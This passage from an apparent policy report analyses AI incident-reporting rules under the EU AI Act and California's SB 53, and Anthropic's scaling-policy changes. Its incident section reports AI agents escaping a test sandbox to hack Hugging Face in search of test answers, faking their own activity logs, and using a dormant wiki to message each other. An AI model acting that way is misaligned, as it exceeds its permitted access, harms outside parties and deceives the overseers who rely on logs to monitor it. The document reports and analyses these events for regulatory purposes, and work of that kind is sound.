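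An alert allows the Commission to use its investigative powers to assess the matter, but does not itself put a model in the class. The "may present" trigger in US chemical law similarly allowed the EPA to order tests. The panel needs specific facts to issue an alert, much as police need them to justify a stop on "reasonable suspicion". A general worry about large models would not be concrete enough, but the volunteers' transcripts might be, since one biologist could point to the step where the model helped.

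### What counts as a serious incident

The Act contains two duties to report serious incidents. Article 73 covers high-risk AI systems, such as tools that screen job applicants. Article 55 covers general-purpose models with systemic risk. According to Prighter's *Chapter 5 (Art. 51 — 56)*, providers of these models must report "without undue delay" to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises them.

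Both duties depend on the same definition. A serious incident is an incident or malfunction of an AI system that "directly or indirectly leads to" at least one of the following:

- a person's death, or serious harm to a person's health
- a "serious and irreversible disruption" of critical infrastructure
- a breach of EU-law obligations that protect fundamental rights
- serious harm to property or the environment.

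The words "leads to" make this wording absolute, because the harm must have happened. But the harm required is far less than the 50 casualties or $1 billion in California's definition of catastrophic risk. The European Commission's *Draft Guidance Article 73 AI Act* (2025) suggests that a single injury requiring a hospital stay can be serious enough. The guidance applies only to high-risk systems and expressly excludes the duty for general-purpose models, so frontier developers can treat its reading of the shared definition as a guide at most.

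The draft treats a disruption as irreversible if, for example, it destroys specialised equipment that is not readily available or corrupts essential records beyond recovery. A power cut that engineers fix within a day would probably not count. If the provider of a high-risk system cannot tell within two days whether the disruption is irreversible, it should send an initial report anyway.

### How sure a provider must be of the cause

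For high-risk systems, the test in the European Commission's draft is whether the harm would have occurred without the incident or malfunction. The causal link can be indirect, as when a system misreads a scan and a doctor who relies on it gives the wrong treatment. The draft also covers an incident that is "likely to be causal", so the link need not be certain.

For general-purpose models, ai-act-law.eu's *Recital 115 Mandatory reporting of risk events* refers to a model whose development or use "causes" a serious incident. *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025), a voluntary document that independent experts drafted to help providers comply with the Act, sets a lower standard. Its safety and security chapter requires a report if the provider either establishes a causal relationship or suspects one "with reasonable likelihood".

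The reasonable likelihood standard applies only to the link between the model and the harm. Suppose an attack has permanently destroyed a hospital's records, and the attackers' methods resemble those of a provider's model. The provider must report if it thinks there is a reasonable likelihood that its model was involved. If it instead thinks its model is reasonably likely to contribute to such an attack next month, it has no duty under the incident rules.

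| Harm | High-risk systems (Article 73) | General-purpose models (Code) |
|---|---|---|
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days | 2 days |
| Serious cybersecurity breach, including theft of model weights | Not listed | 5 days |
| Death | 10 days | 10 days |
| Other serious harm to health, property or the environment, or a breach of fundamental-rights obligations | 15 days | 15 days |

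The time limits for general-purpose models start when the provider becomes "aware of the involvement" of its model. A provider that only suspects involvement might claim that its time has not started. That reading would give the "reasonable likelihood" wording little effect, and the Code calls for interpreting its measures in light of their purpose.

The five-day rule partly fills the gap that SB 53 leaves for stolen weights. A provider following the Code must report a serious theft even if nobody has been hurt. But under the Code's own terms, the Act's definitions prevail, and the Act's definition of a serious incident does not mention cybersecurity. A provider that has not signed the Code could argue that a theft is not reportable until it leads to one of the harms listed in the Act, unless the loss of the weights is itself serious harm to property. Herbosch (2026), in *The EU AI Act Mandates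 AI Incident Reporting*, considers the OpenAI and Hugging Face incident of July 2026 reportable but warns that future incidents may not be.

Near misses, in which a serious incident could have happened but did not, have no reporting deadline. But if a near miss gives a provider "reasonable grounds to believe" that its case for the model's safety is materially weaker, the provider must update its report on the model and give the AI Office access to it within five business days of confirming the update. The AI Office may therefore learn of a near miss, but later than it would learn of an incident.

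### Deciding that a risk is acceptable

The Code of Practice (Samwald et al.) requires providers to assess at least four systemic risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons or accidents; loss of human control over a model; large-scale cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. For each, the provider estimates the probability and severity of harm, in numbers or in words. One example in the Code pairs "probability: unlikely" with "impact: high". The Code has no scale for such words, so a reader at the AI Office could take "unlikely" as more reassuring than the provider meant it to be. Kent feared that readers of intelligence reports would make the same mistake.

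The provider then defines tiers of risk based mainly on the model's capabilities. The tiers must be measurable, and at least one must be a tier the model has not yet reached. The provider must explain which safeguards each tier requires and why its use of the tiers keeps the risk acceptable. The Code does not set a maximum acceptable risk.

When it compares a model with these tiers, the provider must leave a safety margin for three kinds of uncertainty:

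- The risk may grow after the assessment, for instance because the model's capabilities improve.
- The assessment may be wrong, for instance because testers failed to draw out everything the model can do.
- The safeguards may fail, for instance because users get around them.

Suppose a provider's tier begins where a model helps novices complete 50% more steps towards making a pathogen, and a trial with volunteers measures an increase of 30%. The provider thinks that better prompting and future improvements could add another 25 percentage points. Including that margin brings the total to 55%, so the model counts as having reached the tier and needs its safeguards, even though the measured increase is well below 50%. The Code requires only that the margin be "appropriate" for the risk, so another provider with the same results might allow ten points and not have to apply those safeguards.

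A provider may continue developing, releasing or using a model only if it has determined that the systemic risks are acceptable. If it has not determined this, or can reasonably foresee that the risks will soon stop being acceptable, then before proceeding it must add safeguards, reassess the risks and, as necessary, restrict, withhold, withdraw or recall the model.

This places the burden on the provider. If its experts remain undecided, it has not determined that the risk is acceptable and cannot go ahead. SB 1047's requirement of "reasonable assurance" worked similarly. But the provider also makes the first decision, using criteria it wrote. It must normally give the AI Office a detailed justification by the time it releases the model, including its safety margins and the foreseeable conditions under which the justification would no longer hold. The Code does not require the AI Office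 to approve the release first.

One of the introductory principles uses absolute wording. Under it, providers will often have to use state-of-the-art methods to assess and reduce risk, unless they can "conclusively" rule out systemic risk with simpler ones. Hardly any provider could do that for a frontier model, but a provider that can't has to do better testing, which is a much lighter burden than a ban.

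The Code allows lighter treatment for some models based on a comparison with a "safe reference model". This can be a model released before the Code was published, if the provider knows enough about it and has no reasonable grounds to think its risks are unacceptable. The new model must score no higher on relevant benchmarks, apart from negligible or immaterial differences, and the provider must not reasonably foresee any materially different way for it to cause harm. SB 1047's abandoned exemption also allowed developers to rely on comparisons with existing models.

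The Code's signatories include Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Mistral AI and OpenAI, according to Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*. Meta declined to sign, as PPC Land's *Commission releases AI Act guidelines and Meta won't sign code of practice* reports. Signing is not conclusive proof of compliance, and providers that follow neither an approved code nor a European standard must show by other adequate means that they comply.

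### What is in force in December 2026

The duties for general-purpose models began to apply on August 2, 2025. Models already on the market by then have until August 2, 2027 to comply, according to EUbusiness. The Commission gained its enforcement powers on August 2, 2026, and can now demand documents, obtain access to models for evaluation and order providers to reduce risks. It can also impose fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, according to Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026).

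Amendments came into force a few days earlier, on July 27. The Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) explains that they postpone the obligations for high-risk systems. They do not change Articles 51 and 52, including the threshold of 10^25 operations, or delay the new enforcement powers over general-purpose models.

Staffing may limit the use of those powers more than the law does. The Next Web reported in July that the unit responsible for using them had 36 people. "Reason to suspect" is a low standard for starting an inquiry, but a unit of that size will have to choose which suspicions to pursue.

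### Whether compute is still good evidence

The presumption makes sense only if training compute remains a good guide to capability. *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* (Caputo, 2025) argues that this link is weakening. Pretraining is the first and traditionally largest stage of training, in which a model learns from a large body of text. Caputo points to evidence that the gains from enlarging this stage were shrinking, while developers were improving models by letting them reason for longer when answering a question. The Act counts the compute "used for its training", and Caputo thinks regulators would have to stretch that phrase quite far to cover this longer reasoning.

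Caputo also expects the threshold to matter more in practice than the word "presumption" suggests. The Commission cannot evaluate every general-purpose model, so it will tend to use a clear number to choose which ones to examine. If progress no longer depends on enormous training runs, more companies will be able to build dangerous models, and the Commission will find it harder to keep track of them.

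Transformer's *Abandon compute thresholds at your peril* (2024) replies that the alternatives are worse. Without a compute threshold, regulators would have to require costly tests of every new model, including thousands that almost certainly pose no danger, and small companies could least afford them. Other measures, such as the number of users, are often unavailable until after release. Like Koessler and colleagues, the article favors using compute only as an initial filter. It also suggests counting the compute that models use for reasoning, or covering any model as capable as those above the threshold.

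The Act already follows part of this advice. Passing 10^25 operations triggers an assessment rather than a ban, and smaller models with equivalent capabilities can also fall within the class.

But a presumption that shifts the burden of proof has to meet a higher standard than an initial filter, because it should be right about most of the models it covers. AI Frontiers' *How the EU's Code of Practice Advances AI Safety* (2025) pointed out that the threshold captured every frontier model of the time. Some models above the threshold may still have been behind the frontier. The Act defines high-impact capabilities by comparison with the most advanced models, which keep improving, while the threshold has stayed the same. A model trained with slightly more than 10^25 operations may now be well behind the leaders, yet its provider must still argue that it is an exception.

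Raising the threshold would reduce these false alarms, but it could increase misses, since better algorithms let smaller models acquire dangerous capabilities. The Commission would then depend on the provider, the scientific panel or its own staff to notice the danger. Article 51 requires the Commission to update the threshold when necessary to reflect the state of the art. The threshold should rise over time if its purpose is to identify the most advanced models, but fall if its purpose is to identify dangerous ones.

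## One incident under two laws: OpenAI and Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken into Hugging Face's systems during a test. California's SB 53 and the EU AI Act both imposed reporting duties at the time. A California official later said that the incident did not meet the state's threshold, while two Lawfare contributors argue that it was reportable in the EU. Since OpenAI admitted its models were responsible, most of the doubt is about what the laws required.

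### The incident

While OpenAI was running an internal evaluation of its models' hacking skills, some of them left the test environment and compromised part of the infrastructure of Hugging Face, a public platform where developers share AI models and datasets. According to KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law*, the models were looking for the answers to the test. OpenAI had told them to hack, but not to attack anyone outside.

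Hugging Face detected the intrusion, stopped it and announced it on July 16. OpenAI took responsibility on July 21, naming GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable, unreleased model. It was still unclear that month whether the models had taken customer or partner data. *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (Arnold and Llerena, 2026) describes the monetary harm as limited and says there was no physical injury.

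OpenAI then gave two research organisations, METR and Redwood Research, limited access to investigate. Their August report found that about 700 agents had joined the attack and that agents had faked parts of their own activity logs, according to the Mission Local article *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026). The investigators examined only 18 days, although OpenAI had noticed irregular activity in May. They also agreed not to assess how well OpenAI's safeguards had worked.

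### The missing element in SB 53

SB 53 requires a report only for its four kinds of "critical safety incident". New York and Illinois copied those categories, so their laws would raise the same difficulties.

| Kind of incident | What the known facts supply | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Access to, or theft of, model weights | No known theft of OpenAI's weights | The theft, and a death or injury |
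| Harm from a catastrophic risk that materialises | A cyberattack without human direction, and some cost to Hugging Face | Harm near the scale of 50 casualties or $1 billion, if the law requires it |
| Loss of control | Models acting outside the test against OpenAI's wishes | A death or injury |
| Deception of the developer | Faked activity logs | Possibly a demonstrated, material increase in catastrophic risk |

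Deception is therefore the most plausible basis for a duty to report. In July, Arnold and Llerena found some doubt about each of its elements. They could not tell whether the models had deceived OpenAI or had simply used every available means to solve the task, because nobody outside the company knew whether the agents had tried to hide their actions. The later finding about the logs removes much of that doubt, since faking a log misleads whoever relies on it to monitor the agent.

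The deception must also occur outside "an evaluation designed to elicit this behavior". KQED's report that the law expressly excludes the kind of evaluation OpenAI was running seems to read this exception too broadly. Arnold and Llerena point out that OpenAI designed the test to measure hacking on a specific task in a controlled environment, and apparently did not plan for an attack on a real company. If the exception covered everything that happened during a test of a dangerous capability, developers would have no duty to report some of the most informative failures.

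The hardest element is that the deception must occur in a manner that "demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk". Arnold and Llerena argue that better autonomous hacking makes a model potentially more harmful, but that most improvements in AI do too. They also consider a break-in with limited costs and no injuries far short of an attack that kills dozens of people or does a billion dollars of damage.

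There is a reasonable counterargument. The definition of catastrophic risk specifically lists cyberattacks without meaningful human oversight and models that evade their developer's control, and this incident involved both. A developer that unexpectedly sees its models do this has good reason to raise its estimate of the risk.

But the statute does not define the baseline for an increase in risk. The models were presumably just as dangerous the day before the attack, when OpenAI knew less about them. If "increased" refers to the danger the models actually pose, the incident may have revealed a risk without adding to it. The case for reporting is much stronger if the word refers to how much risk a well-informed observer should believe there is.

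Even on that second reading, "materially" leaves room for dispute. Suppose a developer had estimated a 1 in 10,000 chance that its models would cause a billion-dollar cyberattack within a year, and raised that estimate to 1 in 1,000 after an incident like this one. The estimated risk would be ten times as high, which sounds material, but it would have risen by less than a tenth of a percentage point.

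### What California officials said

Jonathan Snow, a deputy director at the Governor's Office of Emergency Services, which receives the reports, told a legislative hearing on August 10 that the incident "did not meet the threshold". A spokesperson for the office later told Mission Local that the law was never meant to cover all cybersecurity incidents at AI companies. The article doesn't quote either of them on which element was missing.

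Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the Assembly's privacy committee, said at the same hearing that it was unclear whether anyone was complying with SB 53. On December 7 her office introduced a bill to strengthen the law. Her office's *ASSURE Act AI Safety Standards, Uniform Review, and Enforcement Act* (2026) calls it "unclear" whether any incident of the past year, including this one, met the threshold.

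"Unclear" seems more accurate than Snow's answer. The absence of injuries rules out the categories for stolen weights and loss of control, but not the possibility that the deception demonstrated a material increase in risk. The Office of Emergency Services also does not make the final decision. Attorney General Rob Bonta, who enforces SB 53, has announced an investigation into the hack. If he sued OpenAI for failing to report, a court would have to interpret what counts as a material increase in risk.

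### The same facts under the EU AI Act

The AI Act also requires harm, but much less of it. The known facts do not suggest a death, an injury or an irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure. That leaves breaches of fundamental-rights obligations and serious harm to property. If the models reached personal data, they may have led to a breach of data-protection obligations, which protect a fundamental right. Hugging Face's losses might count as serious harm to property, although the Act does not define how large a loss must be. DLA Piper (2025) notes that industry has criticised the Act for leaving many terms in the definition undefined or vague.

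The voluntary Code of Practice fits the facts better, because its five-day deadline covers serious cybersecurity breaches and OpenAI has signed the whole Code. The Code's low standard for causation, "reasonable likelihood", made no difference once OpenAI had established that its models were responsible. It would matter if a victim found traces of an AI attacker and several developers each thought the model might be theirs.

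A bigger difficulty is whether EU law covered the models at all. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki*, the reporting duty begins once a provider places a model on the market, and OpenAI said the model mainly responsible for the Hugging Face breach was a research model it never released. The Act also exempts the research, testing and development of models that are not on the market. The exemption does not cover real-world testing, but MLex (2026) reports that it is unclear how the rule applies when a model escapes from a supposedly contained test and affects real systems.

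GPT-5.6 Sol's involvement strengthens the case for a duty, because OpenAI described only the other model as pre-release. A regulator could argue that a marketed model contributed to the breach, even if it was not the main attacker.

Herbosch and Hannes Bastians conclude in Lawfare that the incident was reportable under the AI Act but that future ones may not be. For example, an unreleased model, working alone, might enter a company's servers during a test, look around and leave without touching personal data or damaging anything. The provider could argue that the model was not on the market, that the research exemption applied and that no listed harm occurred. Yet the incident might be just as good a warning that the model would attack outsiders.

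### What OpenAI told the AI Office

OpenAI did inform the AI Office. According to *EU Engages OpenAI and Anthropic After AI Models Hacked Real Companies*, a Commission official said on July 31 that OpenAI and Anthropic, which had disclosed an incident of its own, each told the Commission before going public. OpenAI therefore gave notice by July 21. If it first connected the attack to its own testing after Hugging Face's announcement on July 16, it met the Code's five-day deadline for at least an initial notice.

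The official did not describe OpenAI's message as a formal incident report, and telling a regulator about something doesn't prove that the law required OpenAI to do so. The Commission also could not yet have penalized OpenAI for staying silent. Its enforcement powers began only days after the disclosure, according to Tech Policy Press' *Brussels gains new AI Act enforcement powers as autonomous AI tests regulators*.

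The AI Office has since used those powers. According to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reported in October that the Office had found the two companies' voluntary disclosures insufficient and sent them formal requests for information. The requests covered security, external evaluation and how the companies monitor the use of their models. *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026) notes that lawyers still disagree about whether the Act covers these incidents.

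OpenAI's handling of two other incidents suggests that the threshold is uncertain in practice. It filed a formal report after its agents took over a dormant German wiki and used it to pass messages to each other, although nobody had shown any measurable harm. But it filed none for an incident involving RubyGems, a Commission spokesperson told Euractiv. Euractiv's article, *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité conformément aux règles*, adds that the law is not entirely clear on how serious an incident must be.

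### Calls for a broader trigger

Senator Wiener, who wrote both California bills, told KQED in July that he still considered SB 53 strong. In September he told Mission Local that SB 1047 would have covered the incident and that its critics had been wrong. The same article quotes a former OpenAI employee's rough estimate that SB 1047 would have sped up state AI policy by two years. A spokesperson for Governor Newsom replied that SB 53 was designed to be updated as threats evolve.

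Wiener is probably right about the reporting duty. Under the final text of SB 1047, a demonstrable increase in the risk of critical harm was enough to trigger it, without deception, an injury or a "material" increase. OpenAI could still have argued that the incident did not demonstrate any increase, but its case would have been harder to make than under SB 53. Nobody can tell from the reporting clause whether SB 1047's audits and other safety duties would have prevented the attack.

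OpenAI, which had lobbied against SB 53, asked California on August 21 to strengthen it. The company wants developers to monitor models for potential serious incidents during training and evaluation, according to *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* (Constantin, 2026). OpenAI would define these as "conduct that could bypass a third party's security controls" and compromise confidential information.

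The word "could" makes this a probabilistic trigger, so a developer might have to act on a failed break-in. But the proposal is narrow in other respects. It would cover an attack like the one on Hugging Face, but it might not cover a model that disabled its own developer's logging without affecting another company.

Self-interest may partly explain why OpenAI asked for more regulation. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *OpenAI asks for more regulation after its own cybersecurity incident*, reports one expert's view that stricter rules could help OpenAI keep its lead by hindering competitors. OpenAI said that its new safeguards had caused "great cost and delays to frontier research". That is a reason to look carefully at a monitoring requirement, but a weaker objection to a duty that only requires a short report.

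Arnold and Llerena would instead require reports of events likely to change what governments or the public believe about AI risks, including unexpected behaviour, signs of advanced biological or cyber capabilities, and failures of safety or security. Loss of control or deception would be sufficient for a report but not necessary. They reason that officials often need a report to find out whether an incident involved deception or increased the risk, so the law should not require a developer to settle those questions first. The D.C. Circuit read the testing trigger for chemicals in much the same way, allowing the EPA to order tests on a more-than-theoretical suspicion.

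Their test would easily have covered this incident, but "likely to change what people believe" is also vague. They would let a regulator refine it through rules, and keep narrower categories for more burdensome disclosures.

GovAI's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, a policy brief published in September, makes seven recommendations to US states and the EU:

- require reports of near misses
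- cover incidents that models cause during training, evaluation and internal use
- require independent investigations of sufficiently serious incidents and near misses
- make it easier to trace an agent's actions to its developer
- specify which data developers must preserve
- pilot legal protection for companies that report early and candidly
- make developers plan how to fix failures, check that they do so, and share the lessons across the industry.

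Adding near misses would remove the requirement that an incident cause harm, and covering internal use would close the gap for unreleased models in the EU. Tracing agents and preserving data address the problem of proof, since a developer cannot report an attack it doesn't know its model carried out. The legal protection would go further than the Commission's existing assurance that a report is not an admission of wrongdoing, as described in act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*.

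### Separating harm from proof

The facts do not support the conclusion that SB 53 failed because it demands proof while EU law accepts a reasonable likelihood. One way to find out which features of SB 53 mattered is to change them one at a time while keeping the facts the same.

| Change to SB 53 | Would OpenAI have had to report? |
|---|---|
| Require only a "reasonable belief" that loss of control caused death or injury | No, because nobody was hurt |
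| Count damage to money or property from loss of control, as the July 2025 draft did | Probably, if Hugging Face's costs qualify |
| Remove the harm requirement for loss of control | Probably |
| Require only a "reasonable belief" that deception materially increased the risk | Perhaps |
| Remove the risk requirement for deception, as in the July 2025 draft | Very probably |

The requirement of harm explains most of the result. A lower standard of proof could not have made loss of control reportable, because there was no injury to prove. Even without that requirement, the answer is "probably", because Arnold and Llerena think "loss of control" is hard to define and arguably does not describe this event. The standard of proof matters for deception, where "demonstrates" may have let OpenAI treat an uncertain increase in risk as unreportable. But the size of the increase also matters, and a lower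 standard of proof would not change what "materially" means.

The Code also has a separate category for cybersecurity breaches, which makes the incident easier to report in the EU, but California's law covers unreleased models more broadly because it applies to developers from the start of training. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection notes that the state's reporting form must include a question about whether an incident involved internal use of a model. If the research model had acted alone, SB 53 would plainly have covered the model but perhaps not the incident, while EU law might not have covered the model.

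The different wording also had little effect on who found out about the incident. OpenAI told the public, and according to KQED, a spokesperson told Bloomberg that the company had been in contact with law enforcement and other authorities. A mandatory report in California might not have added much, because the form requires little more than the date, the reasons the event qualifies and "a short and plain statement" of what happened. The AI Office's power to demand further information has probably mattered more than the initial reporting duty.

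Whether California's SB 53 missed something here depends on the danger it is meant to detect. If the law exists to record catastrophes, it correctly excluded a break-in that did limited damage. But the legislature also wanted reports to warn the government of possible threats to the public, and models that attack an outside company without instructions are surely such a threat. On that view, the incident shows that the wording can miss an event legislators wanted to hear about.

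One case is not enough to estimate how often that happens, or how many trivial reports a broader trigger would produce. This case is also unusual because the victim noticed the attack and the developer acknowledged it. From January 2027, the Office of Emergency Services must send the legislature an annual summary of the critical safety incidents it has reviewed. If developers report only what they believe they must, the summary will leave out events they judged to be below the threshold.

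## Anthropic: safeguards when danger cannot be ruled out

In May 2025, before SB 53 became law, Anthropic released its Claude Opus 4 model with stronger safeguards than any of its earlier models. Anthropic had not established that Opus 4 was dangerous enough to need them, and its safety framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, did not require it to do so.

### The trigger in the 2025 policy

In its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025), Anthropic promises not to train or deploy models "capable of causing catastrophic harm" unless its safeguards keep the risk acceptable. The policy groups these safeguards into AI Safety Levels (ASLs). ASL-2, the baseline, includes training models to refuse dangerous requests. ASL-3 adds defences against misuse and theft by sophisticated non-state attackers.

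According to Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025), the capability threshold is the ability to "significantly assist" people with basic scientific or technical backgrounds in obtaining, producing or deploying chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. A model that reaches this threshold needs AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3) protections. When Anthropic announced that it was activating these protections, it explained that the duty also applies to models "if we have not yet determined that they are sufficiently far below" the threshold.

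That second condition puts the burden of proof on Anthropic. If its tests don't settle whether a model has crossed the threshold, Anthropic has to treat the model as though it has.

The wording is less absolute than a requirement to rule out all danger. Anthropic released a smaller model, Claude Sonnet 4, on the same day as Opus 4 and concluded that Sonnet 4 did not need ASL-3 because it improved modestly on the weapons tests. Anthropic also ruled out that Opus 4 needed the next level, ASL-4.

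In the activation report for Claude Opus 4, Anthropic wrote that "we could not rule out the need for the ASL-3 Standard". Its previous leading model, Claude Sonnet 3.7, had been sufficiently far below the ASL-3 threshold but had shown some improvement on tasks related to biological weapons, so Anthropic began preparing the stronger safeguards for the next release. Opus 4 did clearly better than Sonnet 3.7 on some of those tasks, and some outside testers told Anthropic that Opus 4 behaved differently from any model they had tried. In the opening of its announcement, which Longterm Wiki reproduces, Anthropic wrote that "more detailed study is required" to settle the level of risk.

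Anthropic called the step precautionary and said its policy allowed it to use a higher standard than it was sure a model needed. The policy's wording left it little choice, though. Anthropic did not know whether Opus 4 had the capability, but it knew it could not show that the capability was absent, which was enough to meet the second condition.

The duty was fairly mild. The main new safeguard was a set of classifiers, smaller AI systems that read users' requests and the model's answers and block a narrow range of harmful material, at first only material on biological weapons. Anthropic expected the classifiers to need moderately more computing power and to block some legitimate questions by mistake, and it offered exemptions to organisations it had vetted. It also introduced more than 100 security controls to protect the model's weights. If further tests showed that Opus 4 was below the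 threshold, the company could remove the new protections.

### Plans written in two days

The system card for Opus 4, the technical report released with the model, describes one of the trials behind the decision. Participants had up to two days to write a plan for acquiring a biological weapon, and graders scored the plans. A control group could use only the internet, while others also had a Claude model with its safeguards removed. Each group had eight to ten people.

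| Resources | Average score | Compared with control group |
|---|---|---|
| Internet only | 25% (± 13 points) | |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 42% (± 11 points) | 1.7 times |
| Claude Opus 4 | 63% (± 13 points) | 2.5 times |

Anthropic had worked out in advance that an uplift of five times or more would mean significant additional risk, and that 2.8 times or less would keep the risk acceptable. Opus 4's uplift was below 2.8 times, but Anthropic still judged it too close to rule out ASL-3, so the outcome depended on the words "sufficiently far". Based on this test, a policy that required ASL-3 only above 2.8 times would have left Opus 4 with the baseline safeguards.

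The margin was sensible because the groups were small. If the true averages were 38% for the control group and 50% for the Opus 4 group, the uplift would be only 1.3 times. If they were 12% and 76%, it would be more than six times. Both averages are unlikely to be that far off at once, but a result of 2.5 times from about twenty people is too imprecise to show whether a model is harmless or dangerous.

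The trial also tested only part of the threat. A written plan doesn't show whether its author could carry it out, and experts told Anthropic that making such weapons requires practical skill as well as knowledge and often fails. They thought a model would contribute mostly by helping someone repeatedly over a long period.

### Novices in the laboratory

Between June and August 2025, the research organisation Active Site ran a randomised trial with 153 novices, which it reported in February 2026. The participants attempted laboratory tasks that together resembled building a virus from its genetic code. One group could use language models from mid-2025, and the control group relied on the internet.

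Only 5.2% of the group with a model and 6.6% of the group without one finished the core tasks, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The group with a model did better on four of the five individual tasks. On the most favourable one, growing cells, 69% succeeded with a model and 55% without. Pooling the results, the researchers estimated that a model made a novice about 1.4 times as likely to succeed at a typical task, but the plausible range ran from 0.74 (a slight hindrance) to 2.62.

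Tests on a computer had very different results. In another study from February 2026, researchers including staff of Scale AI and SecureBio gave novices biology problems with possible military uses. Novices with language models were about four times as accurate as those with only the internet. They also outperformed experts on most of the tests for which the researchers had expert scores.

The two results are compatible, because a model can give a novice knowledge without giving them the manual skill or the ability to spot a contaminated sample that laboratory work requires. The results also suggest that Anthropic's two-day trial, which rewarded knowledge, overstated how much Opus 4 would have helped a novice who tried to make something.

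### Was it a false alarm?

It is still unclear whether the danger that the threshold describes was real. The laboratory trial is some evidence of a false alarm, since access to models of Opus 4's generation did not noticeably increase the number of novices who completed the whole process. But so few people finished that the trial might not have detected even a doubling of the success rate. A determined attacker could also take longer than one summer, and might have more training than the participants.

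Nor does the absence of a known attack settle it. Once the safeguards were running, nobody could observe what would have happened without them.

However, the decision was correct under the policy's wording. Anthropic had to show that Opus 4 was sufficiently far below the threshold, and neither the evidence from May 2025 nor the later trials would have shown this. Unnecessary protections would also have done only modest harm, because most users kept access to the model and Anthropic could have lifted them.

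A trigger with a low threshold can lead a company to adopt a safeguard, but it cannot ensure that the company applies it everywhere. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, Anthropic disclosed in August 2026 that its blocking classifiers had not run on contractors' conversations with its models for eleven months, from May 2025 to April 2026. The gap began when Anthropic first deployed models with the classifiers.

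### The "zone of ambiguity"

Anthropic soon had the same trouble with another threshold, AI R&D-4, which concerns a model's ability to automate AI research. If a model crossed it, the company would have to describe the most immediate risks from models that pursue goals of their own and explain how it had reduced them. On February 10, 2026, Anthropic said that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed the threshold, but that "confidently ruling out this threshold is becoming increasingly difficult" and required more subjective judgement than the company liked. It had therefore promised to write a sabotage risk report for every future frontier model clearly more capable than Opus 4.5, whether or not the model crossed the threshold.

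Two weeks later Anthropic replaced the whole policy. Its explanation gave biology as an example of a "zone of ambiguity". Anthropic's models now passed most of the tests it could run quickly, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but passing them was not strong evidence that the risk was high either. Anthropic had supported a large laboratory trial, but the results were ambiguous, and more powerful models were available before such studies finished.

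The company also gave political reasons. Governments had acted slowly on AI safety, and policymakers had become more concerned with competitiveness and economic growth.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) separates what Anthropic plans to do itself from what it thinks the whole industry should do. Much of the old structure, in which certain capabilities require certain levels of protection, moved into the industry recommendations. Anthropic itself committed to publishing a "Frontier Safety Roadmap" of goals and regular "Risk Reports", which outside reviewers examine in some circumstances. *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), which took effect in July, keeps the same main parts.

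| | Version 2.2 (May 2025) | Version 3 (from February 2026) |
|---|---|---|
| What calls for stronger safeguards | A model reaches a capability threshold, or Anthropic cannot show that it is sufficiently far below | Anthropic's own plans and roadmap; fixed links between capabilities and safeguards are mostly recommendations for the industry |
| What calls for a pause | The required safeguards are not in place | A significant risk of catastrophe while Anthropic has a significant lead over competitors |
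| What Anthropic must show | That the model is sufficiently far below the threshold, or else that the safeguards meet the required standard | Its assessment of the overall risk, with reasons, in a published report |

The main change is to what happens when the evidence is unclear. Under the old policy, if Anthropic could not rule out a danger, it had to apply a definite set of safeguards. Under the new one, it must explain the uncertainty and defend its judgement that the remaining risk is acceptable. Its promise to pause now also depends on the state of the competition, which is unrelated to how dangerous the model is, so a developer with close rivals could find the risk of catastrophe significant and continue without pausing.

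Anthropic has also changed its thresholds. The contents of its *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, list updated thresholds for the automation of AI research and for the development of novel chemical and biological weapons. A company can have good reasons to change a threshold after learning more about what it measures. But when the company is also approaching that threshold, outsiders need to compare the old and new wording to judge whether the change made the duty easier to avoid.

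### Reasons and objections

*Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, in which someone at Anthropic gives a personal defence of the change, acknowledges that the move away from "hard commitments" will upset some readers. It argues that the commitments were never as hard as they looked, because Anthropic could always revise the policy and had said that it might withdraw important promises if other developers did not make similar ones.

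That is a fair account of the old policy, but it supports the critics as much as the company. A promise that a developer can drop when competitors ignore it is least reliable under heavy commercial pressure. Anthropic had already revised one promise, made in the first version of the policy in 2023, to define ASL-4 by the time it reached ASL-3. When it activated ASL-3 in May 2025, it still had not published a definition of ASL-4, and a spokesperson said that a 2024 revision had made the commitment outdated.

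Chris Painter, METR's policy director, also worried in an interview with *Time* that without clear thresholds the danger could grow gradually, with no single moment that would set off an alarm. The old trigger forced Anthropic to make a decision about Opus 4 at a particular time, even though the evidence was inconclusive. A series of reports that each describe slightly more risk than the last might never force such a decision.

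Anthropic's "zone of ambiguity" explains well why its tests failed to persuade anyone else to act. It is a weaker reason to give up the old trigger, which was written for ambiguous cases and had worked in one. A better argument for doing so is that an unresolved doubt can justify some filters and tighter security more easily than a halt to training that might last until the science improves, while competitors continue.

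Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, suggests that opinions of the company depend on how hard people think the safety problem is. Mowshowitz considers Anthropic's safety culture relatively strong but still inadequate. People who think careful operations will be enough can be fairly satisfied with published reports and goals, but a policy that lets the company proceed on its own judgement looks much worse to those who think the technical problem is far from solved.

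### METR's reviews of the risk reports

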